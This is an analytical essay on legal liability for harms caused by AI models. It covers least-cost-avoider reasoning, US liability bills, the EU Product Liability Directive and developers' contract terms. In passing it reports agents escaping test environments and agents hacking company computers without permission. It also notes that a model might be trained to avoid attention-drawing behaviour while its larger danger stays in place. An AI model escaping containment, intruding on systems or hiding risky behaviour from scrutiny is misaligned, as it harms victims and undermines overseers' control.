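The analysis is harder when several parties could prevent the accident, because a party that never pays has no financial reason to take care. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply Shavell's reasoning to AI value chains and conclude that any company not exposed to liability will invest too little in care. In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed another approach, which makes the party that can avoid the accident most cheaply pay for it. Economists call this party the least-cost avoider.

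### Who should buy the safeguard?

A simplified clinic case, with new invented figures and without start-up I, illustrates this. Each year there is a 10% chance that the assistant's advice will cause a €1,000,000 injury at clinic C, so the expected loss is €100,000 a year. M could spend €60,000 a year training and testing its model on more unusual infections, which would cut the chance to 2%. C could spend €30,000 a year on extra spot checks, which would cut it to 8%.

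| Choice | Cost of safeguard | Expected injury loss | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | €0 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| C's spot checks | €30,000 | €80,000 | €110,000 |
| M's training and tests | €60,000 | €20,000 | €80,000 |

M's safeguard costs €60,000 and prevents €80,000 of expected loss, while C's costs €30,000 and prevents only €20,000. Although M's safeguard costs twice as much, M is the least-cost avoider because only its safeguard prevents more loss than it costs.

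If M is strictly liable for the whole loss, it expects to pay €100,000 a year without its safeguard and €80,000 with it, so it buys the safeguard. If M bears only half the loss, it expects to pay €50,000 without the safeguard and €70,000 with it (€60,000 for the safeguard and €10,000 in liability), so it goes without. C doesn't run its own spot checks either, because they would raise its expected costs from €50,000, its half of the loss, to €70,000. In this example, splitting the loss equally wastes €20,000 a year and leaves patients five times as likely to suffer the injury.

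More generally, if M bears a share *s* of the loss, it buys the safeguard when

€60,000 + €20,000*s* < €100,000*s*

This is true when *s* is more than 75%.

C could try to solve the problem by paying M to buy the safeguard. When they split the loss equally, the safeguard would save C €40,000 and cost M an extra €20,000, so any payment between those sums would benefit both. If C pays €30,000, each company's total cost falls from €50,000 to €40,000. On these assumptions, the two companies would arrange for M to buy the safeguard however the law divided the loss.

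The bargain fails if C cannot observe what M does. M could take the €30,000 and skip the safeguard, which would reduce its cost to €20,000 instead of €40,000. C would then have paid €30,000 and still expect to lose €50,000. A sensible manager at C would foresee this and refuse to pay. C would learn little by waiting to see whether accidents happen, because the chance of five accident-free years is 59% even without the safeguard, compared with 90% with it.

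C could instead pay M to accept the whole loss if an accident happens. M would then buy the safeguard in its own interest, and C would not need to observe it. Strict liability has the same effect without a negotiation, which matters here because C does not know whose model it uses, and a small clinic could hardly change a large developer's standard terms.

However, the example makes the case for putting the whole loss on M look stronger than it often is, because M has only one clinic to protect. If the same €60,000 safeguard protected ten such clinics, M would buy it even if it bore only 8% of their losses. A developer with thousands of customers may find it worthwhile to make an improvement that protects all of them, even if it bears only a modest share of their losses. The argument for full liability is stronger for safeguards that M has to tailor to each customer.

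### When the clinic has the cheaper safeguard

Many risks depend more on how a deployer uses a model than on how the developer trained it. Suppose that C's €30,000 paid for a nurse to check every piece of advice, which cut the chance of injury to 2%, while M's €60,000 cut it only to 8%. C's safeguard would reduce the total cost to €50,000. But if M alone were liable, C would have no financial reason to buy it, and M would not buy its own. The loss would stay at €100,000 a year unless M could make C check the advice.

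When Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act in 2025, she objected, according to PYMNTS, that current rules expose developers to legal risk even when licensed professionals use their tools responsibly. Her bill would protect developers in such cases and replace differing state rules with a single federal standard. This makes some sense for a doctor who reads a draft diagnosis alongside the patient's records. It suits the clinic case poorly, because no professional read the advice on busy evenings and M had not passed on its most useful warning.

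Supporters of developer liability can reply that developers usually know more about a model's weaknesses and can correct them for everyone at once. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds a growing consensus among scholars, with a range of caveats, that AI developers are the least-cost avoiders, meaning the parties who can prevent harm at the lowest cost. The paper does not defend that view, and the caveats matter because the least-cost avoider can differ from one risk to another. A developer is probably best placed to stop a model from helping with a biological weapon, while a hospital is probably better placed to make sure that somebody reads a model's advice before a patient acts on it.

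The law could make the developer strictly liable and still hold the deployer liable for negligence, which would give both a reason to take care. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of a model bill for legislators, takes this approach. The bill would exempt deployers and integrators from the new strict liability but leave existing negligence and product claims in place. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that its author has elsewhere argued for liability that is strict, limited and "exclusive" for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. Making one party exclusively liable makes the right defendant easy to identify, but it removes one of the deployer's reasons to be careful.

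### Models that nobody can recall

An open-weight developer cannot recall its model, so it can do little after release to reduce its liability. If it gives the model away, it also has no fees from the model to pay claims with, whereas a hosted developer can include the cost of accidents in its price.

But the developer still controls the release. Before publishing the weights, it can remove dangerous training data, test how easily someone could strip out the safeguards, or decide to keep the model on its own servers. Liability would affect those choices because the developer cannot reverse them later. The Future of Life Institute would make open-weight developers strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later use or modified version, for five years after release.

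The time limit makes the risk more predictable, but five years of exposure to unlimited claims could still deter a cautious company from ever releasing a powerful model openly. Whether that is desirable depends on the benefits of open models as well as their dangers. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have asked policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defences and increase transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts this, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). A developer that releases a model for free receives almost none of the money that defenders save by using it, so making that developer pay for every attack would discourage some releases that do more good than harm.

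In a statement to the US Senate, Mackenzie Arnold recommended a narrower rule that would make developers and some deployers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Arnold also recommended that Congress consider strict liability for the malicious use of stolen models and openly released weights. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, reasons that the attackers may be small groups without the money to compensate victims.

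### Can courts judge a developer's care?

Critics of strict liability say judges have adapted negligence law to new technology many times and can do so again. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" for complex new situations. He nevertheless urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The two positions are compatible because courts may eventually be able to decide these cases, but only slowly, expensively and inconsistently.

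A leading American case, *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), supports the critics. In 1979 a toxic chemical leaked from a tank car in a rail yard near Chicago, and the railway that owned the yard sued the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical, American Cyanamid, for the cost of the clean-up. Judge Richard Posner refused to impose strict liability. He reasoned that careful handling could have prevented the leak, so negligence law could deal with it. A developer could similarly argue that better testing would have caught M's fault, so the patient should have to prove that the testing was inadequate.

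Supporters of strict liability reply that nobody yet knows how to make a frontier model reliably safe, so a serious risk remains even when the developer is careful. That reasonably describes agents that have escaped test environments at several leading laboratories, but it fits M's problem with infections poorly, because M had found the problem and could have disclosed it in an email. The comparison with dynamite is therefore stronger for some AI harms than for others.

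The Future of Life Institute also argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when the developer holds the evidence about design, training and safety decisions. This affects conduct as well as compensation, as the safeguard calculation shows. Suppose M is solely liable, and the patient has a 90% chance of proving that M's model caused the injury but only a 50% chance of proving that M was careless. Multiplying the two gives a 45% chance of winning a negligence claim. M's expected liability without the safeguard is then €45,000, so a developer that considered only costs would not spend €60,000 on the safeguard.

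Under strict liability, the patient needs to prove only causation. M's expected cost is €90,000 without the safeguard and €78,000 with it, so M buys it. But a legislature could achieve much the same result by giving the patient better access to M's records. If that raised the chance of proving carelessness to 80%, M's expected liability in negligence would rise to €72,000, and the safeguard would again be worth buying. Difficulties of proof are therefore a good reason to change the rules, but they do not by themselves show that strict liability is the right change.

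Strict liability rules can become less strict over time. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how American product liability began as a way around the difficulty of proving negligence, then moved back towards a negligence standard for design and warning defects. The paper considers truly strict liability viable where nobody can identify and assign fault. It also quotes an observation that people have made the arguments for and against strict liability "in exactly the same fashion both in modern and Roman times". The disagreement about whether victims should bear the cost of blameless accidents therefore long predates AI, though AI has given both sides new examples.

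### Who pays in the end

A developer that has to pay for accidents will probably raise its prices. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that charges other companies per token and compares a baseline with a version in which the developer is liable for accidents. It warns that the developer might easily pass the cost of liability on to downstream firms through higher access fees. Small companies might therefore end up paying for a rule meant to protect them.

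Small firms may already be paying these costs, though. In the safeguard calculation, M and C together spend €100,000 a year when they split the loss. If M passes all its costs on to C, C bears the full €100,000, half as compensation and half in fees. Under strict liability, M buys the safeguard and the total falls to €80,000, so C pays €20,000 less. A small firm can therefore pay less overall with a higher fee than with a lower fee and a share of the liability.

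C may be worse off if M has little competition and raises its fee by more than its costs rise. M may also charge every clinic the same fee, so that a clinic with attentive nurses subsidizes one where nobody reads the advice. M could reduce this unfairness by monitoring customers and charging them according to their safety, but that would be expensive and would give M even more power over them.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill would void contracts that make other companies reimburse a frontier developer for its liability. This would stop a developer from presenting a start-up with an unexpected charge after a disaster, which the start-up could not survive. The developer could still pass on the cost by raising its prices. A law that prevented this would remove part of the point of strict liability, because customers should notice that a risky product costs more.

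Suppose C would pay at most €70,000 a year for the assistant, and M's only costs are the safeguard and liability. Under negligence, a careful M owes nothing for the remaining 2% risk and could sell the assistant for €65,000. But the assistant's total cost, including expected injuries, is €80,000. Under strict liability, M would have to charge at least that much, and C would go without. Under Shavell's analysis, this is a success because the assistant's total cost exceeds its value to C.

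That conclusion may be wrong if the assistant also helps people who do not pay for it. If it spares patients €30,000 a year in travel and waiting, it is worth €100,000 in total and the clinic should keep it. Under strict liability, M pays for the harm its model does to patients, but nobody pays M for all the benefits to other patients. The problem is especially serious if an assistant makes fewer mistakes than the nurses it replaces. M would pay for every injury the assistant caused, whereas C would have been liable only for the nurses' careless mistakes, so the safer service could have the larger legal bill.

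This is a strong reason not to impose strict liability for every AI system that gives advice. It is less persuasive for dangers such as an attack on a power grid, where few of the people affected would have gained anything from the risk the developer took.

### Does liability change what companies do?

Senators who support new liability laws expect them to make companies work harder to stop rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The best evidence about strict liability comes from older industries. Under workers' compensation, American employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that deaths at work would be substantially more common without it. But Price Fishback found in 1987 that fatal accidents in coal mines had risen after states made it easier to get compensation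 from mine owners. He attributed this to miners working out of sight of their supervisors and having less reason to be careful once they could count on compensation.

Miners had their own lives at stake, so the comparison with AI deployers is imperfect. Still, the two findings together support the conclusion of the safeguard calculation that making one party pay can improve safety if that party controls the danger, and can reduce it if someone else does.

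Liability also deters too little when the potential loss exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a developer has assets of €50 billion, and its model has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs €1 trillion. The expected loss is €100 million a year, but the company can lose at most €50 billion, so its own expected loss is only €5 million a year. Even under strict liability, it has no financial reason to spend €20 million on a safeguard that would eliminate the risk. After the worst disasters, there might also be no functioning court, or nobody left to sue.

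Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, considers this the central weakness of existing law because he thinks most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate. He proposes making developers pay earlier, through punitive damages (payments on top of compensation) when a model causes a smaller harm in a way that could easily have been far worse. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) calls these incidents "nearly catastrophic".

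In a simplified version of the idea, let *p* be the yearly chance of the catastrophe, *L* its cost, *A* the most the company could pay, and *q* the yearly chance of a near miss. The punitive award *D* that makes up the shortfall is

*D* = *p*(*L* − *A*) / *q*

The developer in the example leaves €95 million of expected loss uncovered each year. If the same weakness has a 5% yearly chance of causing a near miss, such as a brief shutdown of a water plant, the punitive award should be €1.9 billion. The company could pay that, and the prospect of paying it would justify the €20 million safeguard. But if the yearly chance were only 0.1%, the award would have to be €95 billion, more than the company owns.

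Weil accepts this limit. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, an online summary of his proposal, he writes that the proposal can deter large incidents only if they are associated with small incidents that are more likely. It would do little about a model that behaved well until it caused a catastrophe.

A developer might also learn to prevent the small incidents without reducing the larger danger, for example by training a model to avoid behaviour that attracts attention. Weil replies that courts should impose larger awards where preventing the small harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and smaller ones where it would not. That is the right principle, but a court would need to know a great deal about AI to apply it. Strict liability is meant to spare judges from deciding how careful a developer was, but under Weil's remedy they would have to estimate the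 chance of a disaster that has never happened.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the near miss caused €20 million of damage, an award of €1.9 billion would be 95 times that. In 1993 the Court upheld a punitive award more than 500 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in 2007 it held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, and most victims of a catastrophe would be outside it. Weil acknowledges that current law greatly limits punitive damages, and an ordinary statute could not remove the constitutional limits.

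His proposal is most useful for dangers that come with some warning. The break-ins of summer 2026 may be such a warning, since agents that enter a company's computers without permission might later enter a hospital's. Without a warning, governments would have to intervene before the harm occurs, by setting safety requirements or blocking a release.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

The Trump administration supports the idea of liability more than it supports new liability laws. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks think existing law would work better than new rules. But Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, told her that nobody has settled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing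 to harm, or whether users share the responsibility. Several members of Congress want to settle this by statute.

The table compares three federal proposals with the Future of Life Institute's model bill. None of them is law.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | To whom | For what | What the defendant could argue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act, draft | Developers | Third parties | Harm caused by AI agents | Depends on whether Congress removes the need to prove fault or only makes fault easier to prove |
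| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents | Victims, and the state in criminal cases | Hacking by agents | Developers: reasonable safeguards, or no reason to know that the agent could hack. Operators: lack of knowledge |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Developers | Third parties | A model's unintended actions against them | Lack of intent should not help; reasonable care might |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Frontier developers | Victims, and attorneys general seeking penalties | Catastrophic harm | Not that it took care, nor that the model acted unexpectedly |

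Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released her draft CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would clarify developers' liability for harm by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* also reports that the bill aims to make it easier to claim damages. Making claims easier does not necessarily mean imposing strict liability. Congress could give claimants a clear right to sue or shift the burden of proof without making careful developers liable.

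Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would amend the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which requires intentional access. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, as saying he would not bring a hacking charge over these incidents under the current law.

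As 葉 describes the bill, operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would face both if they failed to take reasonable measures against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

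Before the bill's release, Hawley had spoken of liability for "reckless" design, according to Roll Call. The bill's standard, failure to take reasonable safeguards, is easier for a claimant to meet but is still a form of fault. A claimant would not have to show that somebody at OpenAI intended a break-in, but a court would still have to decide how good the company's safeguards should have been. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident could plausibly say it did not know its agents could do this.

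Using the same "should have known" standard for crimes and civil claims is harder to justify. Making a company pay for damage it carelessly failed to prevent is fair to the victim. But sending an executive to prison usually requires more than ordinary carelessness, and the threat of prison might lead staff to write down less about the risks they find. It would be better to impose civil liability for careless safeguards and reserve criminal penalties for people who knowingly ignored the danger.

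The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would also create a federal AI regulator, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. That would include unexpected break-ins by a model, which existing hacking law handles badly. If the final text made developers liable even when they had taken reasonable care, it would come close to the rule Weil recommends for abnormally dangerous activities. If it allowed reasonable care as a defence, it would mainly confirm that a developer cannot escape liability by saying it never meant its model to attack anyone.

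A separate Senate draft from September is fault-based. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. A federal duty of care would give victims nationwide a common standard, but they might lose stronger state protections.

The Future of Life Institute's bill is the clearest example of strict liability, but its scope is narrow. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it applies only if a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, significant disruption to critical infrastructure or $1 billion in property damage. These totals can come from one event or from many smaller ones over any 12 months. All the frontier developers in a chain would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could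 recover the whole loss from any of them. A companion bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless a third party had substantially altered the model.

These proposals are unlikely to help the patient much. The Hawley–Murphy bill concerns hacking, and the strict liability bill would exclude M because its model took only about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The patient is a third party, as the CLAIM and SAFE AI drafts require, but M could argue that a triage assistant that only gives advice is not an agent, and that a wrong answer is not an action "against" anyone.

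## Proving the claim and dividing the payment

The patient in the clinic case could have a sound claim in product liability or negligence and still lose for lack of evidence. Even if the patient wins, they may not receive the full €1,000,000, because start-up I has little money.

### The records a claimant needs

No single company holds all the evidence, and each may keep its part for a different length of time.

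| Record | What it could show | Who holds it | How long it may last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model versions and update dates | Whether the update three weeks earlier made the advice worse | M | No general rule |
| The conversation | What the patient typed and what the assistant answered | I, C and perhaps M; the patient, if they saved it | At least six months for the logs of a high-risk system |
| System prompt and product tests | Whether the instruction to ask few questions mattered | I | Ten years, if they belong to a high-risk system's technical documentation |
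| Changes made by fine-tuning | Whether a modifier introduced the fault | The modifier | No rule in the AI Act for small modifications |
| Safety tests of the model | What M knew about infections | M | Ten years for formal documentation if M signed the EU's code of practice, but internal findings may fall outside it |
| Staff rota | Whether a nurse could have checked the advice | C | Varies by country |

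The AI Act sets the periods for high-risk systems, and those duties have not begun yet. The periods also don't match the time limits for claims. Under the Product Liability Directive, a victim has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A company that keeps its logs for six months could lawfully delete the conversation while the patient still has years left to sue.

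M's copy might disappear even sooner. OpenAI's current business agreement provides for deleting a customer's content within 30 days of the agreement's end, according to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of companies' terms. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer can ask Anthropic to destroy the customer's content promptly, unless the law requires Anthropic to keep it. These terms protect patients' privacy, but deletion can also remove evidence that a patient needs.

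The model version matters because an expert can use it to repeat the conversation. Language models seldom give exactly the same answer every time, so one repetition would prove little. Suppose an expert enters the patient's words 1,000 times into each version, with I's system prompt in place. The old version wrongly recommends waiting in 100 runs, and the new one does so in 600. If *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the two error rates, the chance that the update caused the wrong advice is roughly

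(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ = (0.6 − 0.1) / 0.6 ≈ 83%

The formula assumes that the update never corrected an answer the old version would have got wrong. The expert could run the same experiment with a different system prompt to see how much I's instruction contributed.

None of this is possible if M has deleted the old version. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but that is another voluntary commitment. With open-weight models, anyone can keep a copy and test it without the developer's help.

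### What a European court can order and presume

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), gives victims some help with evidence. After a May 2026 correction closed a one-day gap between the old and new rules, it covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Suppose that I launched its assistant just after that date and the same injury followed.

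The patient would first have to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. A saved copy of the conversation and a doctor's opinion that the symptoms were urgent might be enough. The court must then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. According to the European Union's recitals, this can include new documents that the defendant compiles from its records. M might have to summarise its tests on infections in a form the patient's lawyer can understand, rather than hand over only the raw results. The court can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who may read a document or attend a hearing. Defendants can also request evidence from the patient, such as medical records.

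This duty applies only to defendants. The Directive leaves to national law whether other companies must disclose anything and how courts punish a refusal. The patient therefore has good reason to sue both M and I, even if either could pay the whole sum. C probably isn't liable under the Directive, so the patient may not be able to get its staff rota unless national law requires C to disclose it.

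The patient must normally prove the injury, the defect and the causal link between them, but the court presumes some of these in certain circumstances.

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant fails to disclose evidence that it has a duty to disclose |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal or foreseeable use |
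| The causal link | The product is defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm |
| A defect, the causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that what they need to prove is likely |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

The first presumption makes it risky to hide evidence. If M refused to disclose its findings on infections, the court would presume that its model was defective. But a company can't disclose records that it deleted on an ordinary schedule before anyone complained. The second presumption partly solves this problem, because it also covers products that lack the legally required means of keeping records. The AI Act's record-keeping requirement for high-risk systems will therefore help claimants when it takes effect in 2027 and 2028. Until then, the patient could rely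 on medical device law, which already sets mandatory safety requirements. It is less clear whether M's duty to inform downstream companies counts as a product safety requirement.

An example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use. A calm, well-written recommendation to wait three days doesn't look like one, so the patient would probably depend on the last presumption. The recitals list machine learning as a source of excessive difficulty. The patient would not have to explain how the model works, and it would be enough to show that a defect or a causal link is "likely".

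How much this presumption helps depends on the country. Where courts normally demand a high degree of probability, the 83% from the expert's experiment might not meet that standard by itself but might meet the presumption's lower one. In Ireland, a claimant already has to show only that something is more likely than not, so the presumption adds little unless "likely" means less than that. The Directive gives no figure, and the Court of Justice will probably have to decide what "likely" means.

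Later victims may find it easier to prove a defect, because a court can find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. The recital was written with goods like medical implants in mind, but copies of a software version are even more alike than implants. If one patient proves that a version of the assistant is defective, others who used it could rely on that finding.

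These rules must first pass into national law. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that five days before the deadline, Austria's parliament had no government bill before it. Patients with identical injuries may therefore have quite different rights to evidence for some time.

The Directive does not help a claimant who sues C for negligence. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have made evidence easier to obtain in such cases. But in October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the centrist parties supporting Commission president Ursula von der Leyen disagree about reviving AI liability rules.

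### Discovery in American courts

In the United States, the parties themselves collect evidence through discovery. Each can demand documents, question witnesses under oath and send subpoenas to companies outside the case. Federal rules limit discovery to material that is relevant and proportionate to the dispute. The claimant must usually file a plausible complaint first, which can be hard for someone who has not seen the companies' records.

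Discovery would help the patient more than the Directive in one respect, because the patient could subpoena C's rota or a cloud company's logs even if neither business was a defendant. But discovery is expensive and does not come with a presumption of defect. If a company loses electronic records that it should have preserved for a lawsuit, a federal court can order measures to repair the damage. The court can tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them.

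The copyright case that the *New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI shows how extensive discovery can be. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and the obligation lasted until September. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A single patient could hardly afford a dispute on that scale, but would need only one conversation, two model versions and M's tests on infections.

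### Logs and registers for each layer

Darapaneni and colleagues want companies to record what happens at every layer of a system as it runs. Their proposed "decision–action lineage" would trace the source data through the model's inference and recommendation to the resulting action and its effects, with a separate entry each time one agent hands work to another. In the clinic case, this record could show which model version produced the advice and which instructions I had added.

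Blycha and colleagues would extend the register that ties each AI agent to an identified person or company. They would also register data, and attach machine-readable legal terms to each registered item. Software would check an agent's actions against these terms in real time and record the result. An investigator could then see who had authorised an agent, within what limits, and what it did.

These records would be most useful when agents pass work between several companies, because otherwise nobody may be able to reconstruct what happened. They would be less useful for explaining why a model gave a wrong answer, and they would not reveal what M's staff had learned from internal tests. A company could also write misleading entries unless an outsider could check them. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside their framework among its limits, and a criminal running an unregistered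 agent, for example, is unlikely to fill in the register. The framework also still lacks empirical tests.

Full records also create a privacy problem, because a triage assistant's complete history is a large collection of health data. A simpler rule would have each company keep a short record of the time, the model version and the system prompt for as long as victims can sue, and have the clinic give patients a copy of their conversation with a matching reference number. This would cover much of what the patient needs without requiring M to store anybody's symptoms for ten years.

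### When one company cannot pay

Suppose the patient proves the claim against all three companies, and a court assigns 50% of the responsibility to M, 30% to I and 20% to C. Company I's share is €300,000, but it has only €50,000.

If each company owes only its own share (several liability), M pays €500,000, C pays €200,000 and I pays the €50,000 it has. The patient receives €750,000 and bears the remaining €250,000, despite having done nothing wrong.

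Under joint and several liability, the patient can recover the whole €1,000,000 from any of the three. The company that pays can then claim contribution from the others, meaning a payment towards their shares. If the law spreads I's shortfall over M and C in proportion to their responsibility, M takes five-sevenths of it and C takes two-sevenths:

M: €500,000 + (5/7 × €250,000) ≈ €678,600

C: €200,000 + (2/7 × €250,000) ≈ €271,400

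German law divides an insolvent debtor's share in this way. Without such a rule, whoever paid the patient would bear the shortfall. If M paid first, it would bear €750,000 and C would bear only its €200,000.

The Directive makes companies jointly and severally liable if they are liable under it for the same damage. That would cover M and I. C's position depends on national negligence law, which in many European countries has a similar rule for people who contribute to the same injury.

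American states differ widely. California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses, such as the patient's care and lost earnings, but not for pain and suffering. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the whole sum only if it bears more than 50% of the responsibility. M bears exactly 50%, so a patient in Texas would get €750,000. If M bore 51%, the patient would get €250,000 more.

Joint and several liability seems the fairer rule, at least for companies with a substantial share of the responsibility. When one company cannot pay, somebody has to bear the loss. M chose to do business with I and could have checked its finances or required it to carry insurance, whereas the patient had never heard of I and could have done neither. Large companies object that the rule makes them pay for other people's mistakes. A developer with 5% of the responsibility could end up paying almost everything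 because it is the only defendant with money, and it might respond by refusing to sell to start-ups or by demanding that they buy expensive insurance.

### How contracts move the loss

Companies often decide by contract who will ultimately bear a loss. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse another company for certain claims. Suppose I has promised to indemnify M for any claim about I's products, and I's contract with C limits what C can recover from M, including by way of contribution, to €20,000.

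| Situation | Patient receives | M bears | I bears | C bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company owes only its share | €750,000 | €500,000 | €50,000 | €200,000 |
| Joint and several liability, no special contract terms | €1,000,000 | €678,600 | €50,000 | €271,400 |
| With the indemnity and cap, M pays the patient first | €1,000,000 | €678,600 | €50,000 | €271,400 |
| With the indemnity and cap, C pays the patient first and collects I's €50,000 | €1,000,000 | €20,000 | €50,000 | €930,000 |
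| With the indemnity, if I could pay in full | €1,000,000 | €0 | €800,000 | €200,000 |

The indemnity gives M nothing extra in the third row, because I has only €50,000, whatever it promised. The cap is worth a great deal to M, but only if the patient claims from C. The two companies' costs then depend on which of them the patient sues, even though neither has acted differently.

The patient's right to €1,000,000 is the same in every row that applies joint and several liability, because the patient never signed these contracts. If C could not pay the full amount, the patient could still claim the rest from M.

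The Directive's ban on limiting liability by contract does not cover purely financial losses. JPMorgan, for example, leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

The Directive's one rule on contracts between companies lets a manufacturer agree not to claim reimbursement from a small company whose defective software it built into its product. The manufacturer then cannot recover from that company what it paid the victim. This would protect a small fine-tuning firm that supplied I, but not I itself, which is the manufacturer. A start-up that builds on a large developer's model gets no comparable protection from that developer's claims.

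### What developers' terms provide

The standard terms of large developers are closer to the second set of contracts than to the first.

| Developer and document | Limit on what a customer can recover | Third-party claims the developer covers | Third-party claims the customer covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business agreement, effective 1 January 2026 | Payments over 12 months | Intellectual property | In the May 2025 version, claims about the customer's own applications, its content or its breaches |
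| Anthropic, commercial terms, effective 17 June 2025 | Fees over 12 months | Intellectual property | Claims about the customer's inputs, or about uses that break Anthropic's rules |
| Meta, Llama 4 licence, 5 April 2025 | No lost profits or indirect losses | None | Claims about the customer's use or distribution of the model |

ConductAtlas gives the effective dates of OpenAI's agreement and Anthropic's terms. All three developers in the table supply their models "as is", though OpenAI's May 2025 agreement also promised that its services would match their documentation.

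If M used such a cap and company I had paid it €30,000 in fees over the past year, company I could recover at most €30,000, or 3% of the patient's loss. The customer's promise to indemnify the developer has no such cap in OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms. A patient's lawsuit would concern company I's application and the text that the company and its users had entered into the model, so both indemnities might well apply. These terms therefore shift risk mainly to the smaller company.

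Some exceptions could help I. The cap in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and a court might treat M's silence about a known weakness as either. Under Anthropic's terms, the customer need not indemnify the developer to the extent that a claim arises from the developer's own violation of the law. M's failure to explain its model's limitations could count as such a violation if it broke the AI Act. But I might have to make these arguments far from home, since Anthropic's terms require arbitration in Dublin for disputes with European customers.

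The terms also assign responsibility for particular uses. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, exclude diagnosis and treatment from the intended uses of its services. Their section on ChatGPT for Healthcare tells professionals to verify the output and not to rely mainly on it when making decisions about patients. Another section makes users responsible for what agents do on their behalf. These clauses could defeat a claim by a customer who agreed to them, but a general disclaimer is much less effective against an injured person who never did.

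A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability* (2025) calls the integrator the "squeezed middle". A hospital may demand strong promises about accuracy and legal compliance from the start-up, which cannot get the same promises from its model developer. The start-up must then refuse the contract, raise its price or accept a risk that might bankrupt it.

Bigger customers can get better terms. A version of the agreement that OpenAI offers to American federal agencies, approved on 30 April 2026, removes the customer's indemnity and lifts the cap on liability for injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence. Bargaining power is only part of the explanation, because federal law generally prevents agencies from promising open-ended indemnities. Still, the agreement shows that OpenAI can do business on those terms. Legislators who wanted to protect start-ups could require something similar, for example by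 banning clauses that make customers indemnify a developer for its own negligence.

### Insurance, and what it leaves out

Insurance for company I would solve the patient's problem more directly than any change to the contracts. Cover of €300,000 would pay I's share in full, so the patient would receive €1,000,000 even if each company owed only its own share.

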